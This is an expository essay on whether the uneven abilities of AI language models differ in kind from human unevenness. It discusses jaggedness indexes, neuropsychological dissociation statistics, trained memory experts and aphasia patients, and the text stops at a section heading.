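# Is the Unevenness of AI Abilities Different in Kind from Human Unevenness?

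## What is being claimed when AI abilities are called unlike any human's?

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with human performance on the same tasks. A jagged system does far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and the tasks it fails are often ones that most people find easy. The word applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are first trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and then trained further to answer questions, write code and solve problems.

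Two examples from 2026 show how uneven AI abilities can be. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Users of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that year, in February, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. All of them recommended walking, which would leave the car behind.

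The two results are nearly nine months apart and may come from different versions of Claude, so together they don't measure a single system. They do show why people compare AI with human minds, since it is hard to picture a person who could find the proof but would get the car wash question wrong. Some researchers hold that no human mind has ever been uneven in this way. Others answer that people are just as uneven, especially savants and patients with brain injuries. Much of the disagreement depends on what "different in kind" means.

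### Where the word comes from

The image of AI abilities as jagged comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which studied management consultants working with and without GPT-4. It described a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI does some tasks easily, while others that seem about as difficult are beyond it. In his July 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the word to the models themselves, which could solve complex mathematical problems yet got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 study, replied to the post three minutes later with a link to the study, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across the phrase before.

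Dell'Acqua and colleagues used "jagged technological frontier" to describe which pieces of work one could hand to a machine, without making any claim about how human minds are built. Karpathy introduced the contrast with people in his post, where he changed the noun from "frontier" to "intelligence".

### Terms for comparing abilities

An *ability profile* is the set of one person's or one system's scores across many different tasks. A school report with a mark for each subject is a small one. The marks don't compare directly, though, since 60 per cent may be a fine result in one exam and a poor one in another. Psychologists therefore convert each into a *standardised score*, or z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of a *reference group*. The reference group is simply the people whose average and spread set the scale. In symbols,

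$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the score, $\mu$ the reference group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring jaggedness, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. The model scored 13.20 points on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, its z-score was −1.02, about one standard deviation below the human average. Such a gap between two of a system's scores makes its profile jagged.

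The reference group's average is zero on every task by construction, so the typical human profile is flat. Morris and colleagues accept this and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people in general counts as smooth, even if those might look lopsided by another standard. The claim that "AI is jagged and humanity is not" therefore partly reflects how jaggedness is measured. An individual person can still be jagged, because their scores can differ from zero, as an AI system's can.

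Researchers have terms for unusually uneven abilities in people. A *dissociation* is a gap between one person's scores on two tasks that is abnormally large compared with the gaps seen in healthy people. For example, some stroke patients can write a sentence but can't read it back. A *savant* is a person with a developmental condition or brain injury who has one skill far above their general level of ability. For example, a savant might be able to name the weekday of any date in the past century but need help with shopping.

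Those two words describe individuals, whereas the *positive manifold* is a pattern in populations. Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively, so children with large vocabularies also tend to do better than average at arithmetic. Psychologists often summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation shared by a set of tests. Someone guessing a stranger's arithmetic score from their results on ten other tests would be relying on roughly this factor.

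### Coupled minds, and the reply

Karpathy's 2024 post contrasted the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. He made the same contrast in March 2026 in an interview with Sarah Guo, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He said that working with a coding agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once, and that you wouldn't find this combination in a person because human abilities are "a lot more coupled".

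This is a claim of degree, since in the fuller quotation from the interview in MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, Karpathy adds that people "definitely have some" jaggedness. A few months earlier, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) approvingly reproduced a diagram in which the human outline is also jagged, but with its points in different places. So the best-known proponent of this view holds that human minds are less uneven in this way and that their abilities are more closely linked. Anyone who makes the stronger claim, that no human mind has ever been uneven in this way, has to defend it against the most uneven people on record, not just ordinary people.

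The other side starts from the undisputed fact that no single person is equally good at everything, as Morris and colleagues put it. Guo replied similarly in the interview that a person can be very good at mathematics and still tell a terrible joke. Karpathy agreed, but said his point was that many people had expected better models to improve automatically in every domain at once, and the models had not. He told No Priors that models could by then work for hours on a programming task, but when asked for a joke, they still told the same one about atoms as three or four years before.

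A bolder version of the reply says that people are as jagged as the machines but hide it. The fullest case for this comes from MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter rather than an authority on cognition. It offers two explanations. People have some idea of what they are bad at and avoid it. Observers also want a consistent picture of a person, so someone who admires an entrepreneur's successes will play down the same entrepreneur's follies. The newsletter's main example is Isaac Newton, who wrote more on alchemy and biblical chronology than on physics and mathematics combined.

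Newton is a poor example. Nobody could have turned base metal into gold, so his failure to do it is little evidence of a weak spot in his abilities, whereas nearly everybody can work out that a car has to be there to be washed. A great mathematician who reliably fails at something a ten-year-old can do would help the case, but the newsletter includes no such example.

The mechanisms are more persuasive than the example. Adults who can't sing mostly avoid singing in company, whereas a chatbot has to take whatever millions of users type into it, and its funniest failures spread online. Researchers also select for failure. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built the 1,145 questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, each with a hidden catch, by revising candidates and keeping ones that tripped a model up. They state that the collection is meant to expose weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often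 such failures happen in everyday use. Everyday impressions therefore probably exaggerate the machines' unevenness and understate people's, though anecdotes can't show by how much. Psychologists' test batteries avoid this problem by giving everyone the same tasks, with no choice of which to attempt. If people still perform fairly evenly on them, concealment doesn't explain their apparent evenness.

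### Four meanings of "different in kind"

The two camps often argue about different things because the phrase "unlike any human's" covers several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Four of these claims are worth separating. Each can serve as a test, which AI systems pass if they differ from people in that respect.

The simplest claim is about *depth*: the gap between an AI system's best and worst skills is larger than any seen in a person. Karpathy's description of a PhD student and a 10-year-old in one body appears to be a claim of this kind. Testing it requires a comparison with the extremes of the human range, including savants and neurological patients, and a single well-documented person with an equally large gap would refute it. Because depth is a matter of quantity, some will doubt that it could ever amount to a difference in kind. A large gap is also not enough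 to make a system puzzling. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet nobody thinks calculators pose a deep puzzle about minds. Language models are more puzzling because they attempt almost everything people do with words and symbols, and their gaps fall within that range.

*Structure* is about how abilities vary together. The claim here is that AI systems' abilities do not rise and fall together as human abilities do. The relevant human fact is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. No individual can refute it, not even a savant, just as one tall man with small feet does not refute the correlation between height and shoe size. Testing the claim requires scores from many people and many AI systems.

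The claim also depends on what "coupled" means, because the word has been used in at least three senses. The first is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. The second concerns development, since a growing child gets better at nearly everything at once. Karpathy's 2024 sentence combined these two. The third is narrower. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, wrote that a person's skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI. The stale joke is evidence about development, or its nearest machine equivalent, the change from one version of a model to the next, not about whether models that are better than their rivals at code are also better at humour.

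*Failure pattern* is the claim that AI errors fall on items people find easy, or that they are erratic and go unnoticed. Suppose a pupil and a program each get 80 sums right out of 100. The pupil misses the 20 hardest, while the program misses 20 scattered through the test, including 7 + 5, and misses different ones when it takes the same test again. The claims about depth and structure don't cover this difference, because both are based on total scores.

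Early evidence for this claim includes Karpathy's example of models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. The Yale Review essay adds that models may answer a question correctly in one wording but fail it in another that a human reader would consider equivalent, and that they write confident summaries of books that do not exist. Such examples date quickly. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. The claim about the pattern can still hold, though, if new oddities keep appearing as old ones are fixed.

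It may also be unclear whether a system made an error because it lacks an ability or because it failed to use one it has. *Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does on a given test under given conditions. A tired driver who misses the turn home still knows the way. If a model's strange mistakes are like this, they reveal less about the limits of its abilities than they appear to, although they may still be unlike the mistakes a tired person makes.

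The remaining claim, *origin*, is that the causes of AI unevenness have no human counterpart. In the 2025 review, Karpathy argued that everything about how a language model is made differs from how a person is made: the architecture, the data, the training algorithms and, above all, what the process rewards. Evolution shaped human brains for a tribe's survival, while training shapes models to imitate text, collect rewards on mathematical puzzles and win users' approval. Models' abilities then spike near subjects where a computer can check the answers, because developers can train on those the longest.

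Hardly anyone would deny that AI and human abilities have different histories, but how finely to describe those histories is open to dispute. Adjusting billions of numerical weights to predict text has no parallel in anyone's childhood, but practising most where the marking is quickest and clearest has many. A school that drilled its pupils only in subjects with answer keys would presumably turn out some pupils with uneven abilities. A defender of the origin claim has to show that the causes with no human parallel are the ones that produce the gaps.

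An AI system could pass any one of these tests and fail another. Its gaps might be no deeper than a savant's, yet it might make errors where no savant would. Abilities might be correlated across AI models much as they are across people, even if every model had an enormous gap between mathematics and common sense. A stroke and a training run might produce similar ability profiles through unrelated processes. Guo could therefore be right that individual people have steep gaps, and Karpathy could also be right that human abilities are on the whole more tightly coupled. Whether AI unevenness is different in kind may have no single answer.

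## How can a person's unevenness and a machine's be measured on one scale?

Testing whether AI systems have deeper gaps than people requires a measure that applies to both. AI researchers have recently proposed an index of how uneven a model's scores are. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have long worked on the related question of how large a gap between two of a patient's scores must be to count as abnormal. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage, and the research it lists uses the word for several things, including models that become less accurate when they spend more steps on reasoning. The comparison with people concerns unevenness across tasks.

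### The jaggedness index

The proposal from Morris and colleagues begins with a choice of tasks. They could come from a list of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, from practical skills such as coding, or from the work that people actually give to AI models. The evaluator then standardises the model's score on each task against people's scores, and clips any result that lies too far from the human average:

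$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The fraction is the model's z-score on task $i$, with people as the reference group. $C$ is the clipping limit. If $C$ is 3, a model 12 standard deviations above the human average counts as 3 above it. Without a limit, one superhuman score could outweigh all the others, and a task that no person can do would give an infinite score because the human standard deviation would be zero.

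The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}'$ is the average of the clipped scores. A model that is equally far above people on every task has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. The highest possible value is $C$, which a model would reach if half its scores were at the upper limit and half at the lower.

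In Morris and colleagues' Gemini example, the mathematics competition is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for school students. The visual puzzles are ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores of +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles average 0.49, and each is about 1.5 away from that average, so $J$ = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores are +2.29 and +0.47, so $J$ = 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks and also more even, because its visual score rose by 1.49 and its mathematics score by only 0.30.

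With two tasks, $J$ is always half the gap between the scores. With more tasks, it also depends on how many of each kind are included. If a test battery had nine mathematics contests and one set of visual puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on every contest, its $J$ would be 0.90 instead of 1.50, even though the gap between its best and worst scores would be the same. Morris and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse these benchmarks.

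### When is a gap abnormal?

A $J$ of 1.50 gives no indication of how unusual such a profile would be in a person. Neuropsychologists face this question whenever a patient does well on one task and badly on another, since healthy people have gaps too. Their answer is to compare the patient's gap with the gaps of healthy people, whom they call controls. John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite developed most of the modern tests for this, which Rittmo and McIntosh review in *The R package singcar*, a guide to statistical software. The basic measure is

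$$Z = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the patient's standardised scores on the two tasks and $r$ is the correlation between the tasks among healthy people. The bottom line is the standard deviation of healthy people's gaps. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2$r$.

How unusual a gap is depends on how strongly the two tasks correlate. When they are closely related, healthy people score about equally well on both, so even a modest gap is remarkable. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 1 healthy person in 5 would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's 1.82 between two unrelated tasks ($r$ = 0), compared with about 1 in 21,000 between two tasks that are nearly the same ($r$ = 0.9). $J$ would be 0.91 in both cases because it doesn't account for the correlation between tasks.

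The formula also assumes that researchers know the average, spread and correlation in the whole healthy population. Often they have only a few dozen controls, or fewer. Small samples tend to underestimate the spread, and dividing by too small a spread makes the patient look more abnormal than they are. For a single score, the remedy is a modified t-test:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

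where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of $n$ controls. Suppose a patient scores two standard deviations below the average of five controls. An ordinary z-score would suggest that about 1 healthy person in 44 does worse, but the corrected test puts it at about 1 in 14.

Rittmo and McIntosh illustrate the test with DF, a patient whose brain damage impaired her ability to recognise shapes by sight. Researchers measured how strongly she experienced the size-weight illusion, which makes a small object feel heavier than a larger one of the same weight. When she had only visual cues to size, her score was 1.75 standard deviations below the average of 28 controls. The test estimates that 4.8 per cent of healthy people would score lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 12 per cent, so even a control group that is fairly large for this field leaves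 much doubt about how rare a score is.

Gaps are harder to test than single scores because the difference between two t-distributed scores doesn't follow a t-distribution. Crawford and Garthwaite adopted an approximation that keeps false alarms close to the intended rate even with five controls. But it works badly when a patient is extreme on both tasks in the same direction. In one simulation, it wrongly found a dissociation in up to 35 per cent of cases that had no real gap but were eight standard deviations from the average on both tasks. At that distance, a 10 per cent error in estimating either task's spread shifts that task's score by nearly one standard deviation. Few patients are that extreme, but an AI system might be eight standard deviations above people on two tasks at once. Crawford and Garthwaite turned to Bayesian versions of the test partly because of these false alarms.

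### Does a dissociation require a deficit?

The formal criteria for a dissociation require a deficit, meaning an abnormally low score, as well as a large gap between two tasks. A "classical" dissociation requires a deficit on one task, and a "strong" one requires a deficit on both. Robert McIntosh, a neuropsychologist at the University of Edinburgh, would drop the deficit requirement, arguing in *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* that only the difference between the tasks is logically necessary. In his simulations, the simpler criterion detected more real dissociations and still kept false alarms rare.

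The gain matters because comparisons of one patient with a control group often miss real effects. McIntosh (2017), in the abstract of a talk on the proposal, called them "inherently low-powered". Recruiting more controls has a limited benefit because it gives a more accurate estimate of how much healthy people differ but doesn't reduce those differences. Suppose that a brain injury widened every patient's gap by two standard deviations of the healthy gaps. Because patients' gaps would have differed before the injury, a test with unlimited controls and the usual 5 per cent threshold would still miss nearly half of the patients.

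For AI systems, dropping the deficit requirement makes an even bigger difference. If a deficit means a score in the bottom 5 per cent of healthy people, the cut-off is a z-score of about −1.64. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of −1.02 is above that, and Gemini 3 Pro is above average on both tasks. Under the older criteria, neither model could show a dissociation, however good it was at mathematics, and neither could a savant who was brilliant at one thing and ordinary at everything else. The simple criterion fits the question about depth better, because that question is about the size of a gap, whether or not its lower end counts as an impairment.

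### Gemini's gaps by the neuropsychologists' method

The two methods are easy to combine because both start from standardised scores. The table shows the results of applying the neuropsychologists' formula to the Gemini figures, assuming normally distributed scores and a large control group. The last two rows give the share of healthy people who would have a gap at least as large in either direction.

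| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, z-score | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual reasoning, z-score | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Gap between the scores | 3.01 | 1.82 |
| Share of people if $r$ = 0.5 | about 1 in 380 | about 1 in 15 |
| Share of people if $r$ = 0.3 | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 8 |

On these figures, the older model's gap would be rare in a person. If $r$ were 0.5, about 100 people in a town of 38,000 would have a gap that size. The newer model's gap would be unremarkable.

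This is only an illustration, because the values of $r$ are assumed. The human figures for the two tests come from different groups of people, so we can't calculate the correlation from them. The gap would also look less unusual with a small control group. With 20 controls and a correlation of 0.5, Crawford and Garthwaite's test would put the gap of 3.01 at about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 380.

The choice of tasks also matters, because the table's odds apply to a pair chosen before anyone saw the scores. Morris and colleagues picked this pair partly because the older model's scores on it point in opposite directions. Ten tasks make 45 pairs. If every pair correlated at 0.5, about 1 healthy person in 13 would have a gap of 3.01 or more in at least one pair. Anyone who picks out a model's worst and best results should therefore compare the gap between them with people's largest gaps, not their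 typical ones.

### Gaps too deep for the index

Clipping stabilizes the index but removes the information that the claim about depth depends on. With $C$ = 3, no gap can be larger than 6 after clipping. A model that scored +12 on one task and 0 on another would have a $J$ of 1.50, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its gap before clipping would be four times as large.

The index can even fall while a gap grows. If a model improves from +3 to +12 on its best task and from −1 to 0 on its worst, its real gap widens from 4 to 12, but $J$ drops from 2.0 to 1.5, so the model appears smoother. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human benchmark such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1). That would give the ceiling a clearer meaning, but it would hide just as much. They also mention a measure based on medians,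 which is less sensitive to outliers.

The tests themselves impose a lower ceiling. Full marks give a z-score of only 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the visual puzzles, so as models approach perfect scores on both, $J$ has to approach 0.47, whatever happens to the underlying abilities. A model that can only just solve every AIME problem gets the same score as one that can do much harder mathematics, and Gemini 3 Pro, with 14.25 out of 15, had almost no room left to improve. Some of the apparent smoothing from one Gemini model to the next may come from the mathematics test having too few hard questions.

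### The average person and actual people

The average person's profile is flat, so its $J$ is 0, but hardly any real person has a $J$ of exactly 0. Psychologists have long calculated nearly the same statistic for individuals, called *dispersion*. It averaged about 0.70 among the healthy young adults tested in *Intra-Individual Variability Across Fluid Cognition Can Reveal Qualitatively Different Cognitive Styles* (De Felice and Holland, 2018).

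A model's $J$ should therefore be compared with the values that individuals get on the same number of tasks, not with 0, because any individual would look jagged by that standard too. If all tasks correlate at 0.5, people's $J$ will average about 0.7 across a long battery but only about 0.4 across two tasks, because two scores tend to spread less around their own mean than many scores do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50 is then nearly four times the average person's two-task value, and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 is a little over twice that value.

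### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference group can change the result more than any of the formulas. To enter the AIME, students must reach a qualifying score in earlier contests, according to the Mathematical Association of America's notice *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. The MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000* reports that 106,994 students officially took one of those contests, the AMC 10, that year and 1,201 of them qualified, or about 1 in 89. The thresholds change from year to year, but the "human average" of 6.24, which Morris and colleagues do label an expert average, still comes from a highly selected group.

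The visual puzzles have a very different reference group. Their human scores come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile therefore compares its mathematics with talented teenagers' and its visual reasoning with ordinary adults'. This makes the gap between the two abilities look smaller than it would if ordinary adults were the reference group for both.

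To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that adults in general would average 0.5 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would then rise from +1.99 to +12.7, and $J$ from 1.50 to nearly 7. Clipping the score to +3 would reduce $J$ to 2.01, but even the clipped gap would occur in only about 1 person in 17,000 if $r$ were 0.5, instead of 1 in 380. Using experts as the reference group for both tasks would also change the scores. If the visual task's reference group were puzzle enthusiasts who averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10, Gemini 3 Pro's visual score would fall from +0.47 to −1.5.

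The visual score is also uncertain because the standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points in LeGris and colleagues' study describes how much the 400 puzzles varied in difficulty, not how much people varied in skill. Each participant was due to attempt only five puzzles. About 34 per cent solved every puzzle they tried and 17 per cent solved none, which implies a standard deviation between people of at least 33 points. Using 33 points would put Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.7 standard deviations below average instead of 1.02. The right value is uncertain, though, because part of the 33 points comes from luck in which five puzzles each person drew.

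The human average is uncertain as well. Morris and colleagues use 64.2 per cent, which is the success rate after three attempts. The rate after two was 60.2 per cent. About a quarter of the participants left before finishing, and LeGris and colleagues estimate that the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9 to 68.9 per cent, depending on how those participants would have done on the remaining puzzles. That range alone would put Gemini 2.5 Pro's score anywhere between −0.65 and −1.22.

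*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, would fix much of this. It recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, and comparing the systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. If the same adults took every task, researchers could also calculate the correlations needed for the dissociation test.

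Burnell and colleagues would replace z-scores with the percentage of people that a system outperforms. Percentages suit a test like the AIME, where most adults would score close to zero and a standard deviation would mean little. However, percentages capture the size of a gap even less well than clipping does, because a system that narrowly beats the best person in the sample and one that is a thousand times better would both score 100 per cent.

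## How uneven do human abilities get?

Every healthy adult is better at some things than at others, and a long series of tests makes the differences look large. Schretlen, Munro and colleagues gave 197 adults 15 tests that produced 32 standardised scores, then subtracted each person's lowest score from their highest (*Examining the Range of Normal Intraindividual Variability in Neuropsychological Test Performance*, 2003). The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations. In 66 per cent of people the gap was more than 3, roughly the distance between the 7th percentile and the 93rd.

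### Why healthy people have wide gaps

Chance explains most of this. Suppose that a person's 32 scores had nothing to do with each other, like 32 random draws from a normal distribution. The highest and the lowest would then be about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average. Real scores correlate, which narrows the gap. If every pair of scores correlates at $r$, each score is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for all of a person's scores and has a variance of $r$, and the other is specific to that score and has a variance of 1 − $r$. Subtracting the lowest score from the highest cancels the shared part, so only the specific part matters:

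$$\text{average gap} \approx 4.1 \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 the average gap is about 3.5, and with 0.4 it is about 3.2. A correlation just under 0.4 would give about two thirds of people a gap above 3, which is close to what Schretlen and colleagues found. So a gap of 3 between someone's best and worst results on a long battery of tests is ordinary.

The gap of 6.1 is harder to explain this way, because on the same assumptions the largest gap among 197 people should be about 5. It may be larger because some test scores don't follow a bell curve. If nearly everyone finishes a task with one or two errors, a person who makes ten will be many standard deviations below average without being very bad at it.

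Noise also accounts for part of every gap. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave people common cognitive tests three times over two weeks. A person's scores on the same test varied as much between sessions as scores vary between age groups, according to the University of Virginia's *Cognitive Scores Vary as Much within Test Takers as Between Age Groups*. Luck probably raises a person's highest score and lowers their lowest, which widens the gap between them. If noise made up a fifth of the variance of each score, removing it would shrink an average gap of 3.2 to about 2.6.

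Clinicians care most about the bottom of the profile, because a low score may be a sign of brain damage. In a 2009 review, Binder, Iverson and Brooks found that low scores are common in healthy people too. *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability* (Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues, 2015) reports on 20 scores from each of 530 healthy adults in Switzerland. Of these adults, 73 per cent had at least one score below the 16th percentile, a common cut-off for mild impairment, and 17 per cent had at least one below the 2nd. If the scores had been independent, the figures would have been about 97 and 33 per cent.

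Counting low scores is a poor way to measure unevenness, because a person who is slightly below average at everything will have many of them. Among people with less than 12 years of education, 73 per cent had three or more scores below the 16th percentile, compared with 38 per cent of those with more. But Tanner-Eggen and colleagues found no difference between the educational groups in dispersion, the spread of a person's own scores. They describe dispersion as relatively small in healthy people.

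Highly intelligent people have uneven abilities too. *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence* (2013) reports on 46 healthy, well-educated people. Their scores generally ranged from 2 standard deviations below their own IQ to 1.5 above it. None had an even profile, and 59 per cent had at least one score that a clinician might call impaired.

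### What practice can do

Practice can create much larger gaps than these. In the late 1970s, an undergraduate known as S.F. practiced listening to random digits, read at one per second, and repeating them in order. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, report that his span rose from 7 digits, which is about average, to about 80 after more than 250 hours of practice. His span for random consonants was still about 7.

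The published figures differ slightly because they come from different points in his training. Chase and Ericsson (1979) put his span at 38 digits after about six months and 70 a year later. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the report in *Science*, gives 79 digits after more than 230 hours.

Most people have a memory span of 5 to 9 items. The standard deviation is probably less than 2 digits, but even if it were 2, S.F.'s span of 80 digits would be more than 36 standard deviations above average. S.F.'s span for letters was average, although the two tasks differ only in what the experimenter reads out.

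S.F. described what he had been doing after each trial, and his descriptions help explain the result. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and for the first time he described a system. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group couldn't be a time, he turned it into an age or a date, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6.

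Each group of three or four digits thus became a single item that he already knew something about and could store in long-term memory. To recall the groups in order, he also needed a fixed arrangement of them, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure. After two years he could recall over 90 per cent of the digits from a whole session, up from almost none at the start. The system depended on his knowledge of running times, which letters can't represent, so there was no reason for his letter span to grow.

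S.F. apparently had no unusual gift, since Chase and Ericsson describe his memory and intelligence as average for a college student. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes how two young adults with average spans later learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits, using a training programme based on Chase and Ericsson's theory. It therefore seems that at least some ordinary people can reach a gap of 36 standard deviations if they practise for long enough. The gap is so large because the comparison is with people who have never tried. Among people with the same training, S.F. might be about average.

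Trained skills can be narrower still. In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues studied Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi. He was exceptional at learning digits at his own pace, but his digit span was normal and he had no advantage when someone else set a fast pace. Similarly, after looking at a board with 32 pieces for five seconds, chess masters can reconstruct nearly the whole position, whereas a novice remembers where three or four pieces were.

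### Losing language and keeping arithmetic

Brain injury also produces gaps, by removing an ability a person used to have. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke in the left half of the brain, is especially relevant because people use language in so many other tasks. If someone can lose most of their language and still calculate or reason, then one ability can survive the loss of another even when the two seem inseparable in healthy people.

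Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three could match many single words to pictures but had almost no grammar left. Shown a picture of a man killing a lion and another of a lion killing a man, they could not tell which one a sentence described. The table shows their scores.

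| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding spoken sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Understanding written sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
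| Calculations with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Some of the arithmetic had the same structure as the sentences. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, much as swapping the nouns in the lion sentence changes its meaning. On 40 subtractions that included both orders, the three men scored 40, 35 and 37. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), a person who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Across the 64 calculations with brackets, the men made this mistake only four times, once and twice, respectively.

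They did not seem to be translating the sums into words, because two of them had trouble with number words. S.A. understood every numeral from 0 to 20, but when he heard a number in that range, he could pick out the matching written word only 43 per cent of the time. P.R. could say number words, but to name a quantity he had to count up from one and stop at the right place. He couldn't name zero, because the count he had learned by heart started at one.

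Varley and colleagues conclude that the men's basic computational procedures were intact. That is generous to S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics, who got only 11 of 20 divisions right. The study also had no healthy comparison group for the arithmetic, so nobody can calculate how many standard deviations separate the men's performance on arithmetic from their performance on sentences.

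A later experiment allows that comparison. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested S.A. and P.R. again, along with healthy people of about the same age. In one task, participants looked at drawings and judged whether each event was plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, or implausible, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. In the other, they saw the same drawings with a sentence under each and judged whether the two matched.

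S.A. judged 91.0 per cent of the drawings correctly and P.R. 84.6 per cent, compared with an average of 95.7 per cent for the healthy group. On the matching task they scored 60.8 and 46.4 per cent, compared with the healthy group's 98.3. The healthy group's standard deviation on that task was only 1.1 percentage points, so the two men were about 34 and 47 standard deviations below average. On the drawings they were 1.2 and 3.0 below. A formal test for a dissociation between the two tasks was highly significant in both men.

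These gaps are about as large as S.F.'s, and their size also depends on how little healthy people differ. Almost all healthy adults match simple sentences to pictures almost perfectly. Anyone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 44 standard deviations below them, and nobody could score much lower without getting the answers systematically wrong. On a task that is easy for nearly everyone, standard deviations show that a failure is abnormal but exaggerate differences in how bad it is.

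The men also kept some abilities that have little to do with numbers. In Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test that uses no words, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern. On the easier version, S.A. scored 36 out of 36 and P.R. 34. On a harder version, S.A. scored 53 out of 60 and P.R. only 36. S.A.'s visual working memory was at the 90th percentile for healthy people of his age, although he had been unable to name any pictures aloud.

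### The dispute over aphasia and reasoning

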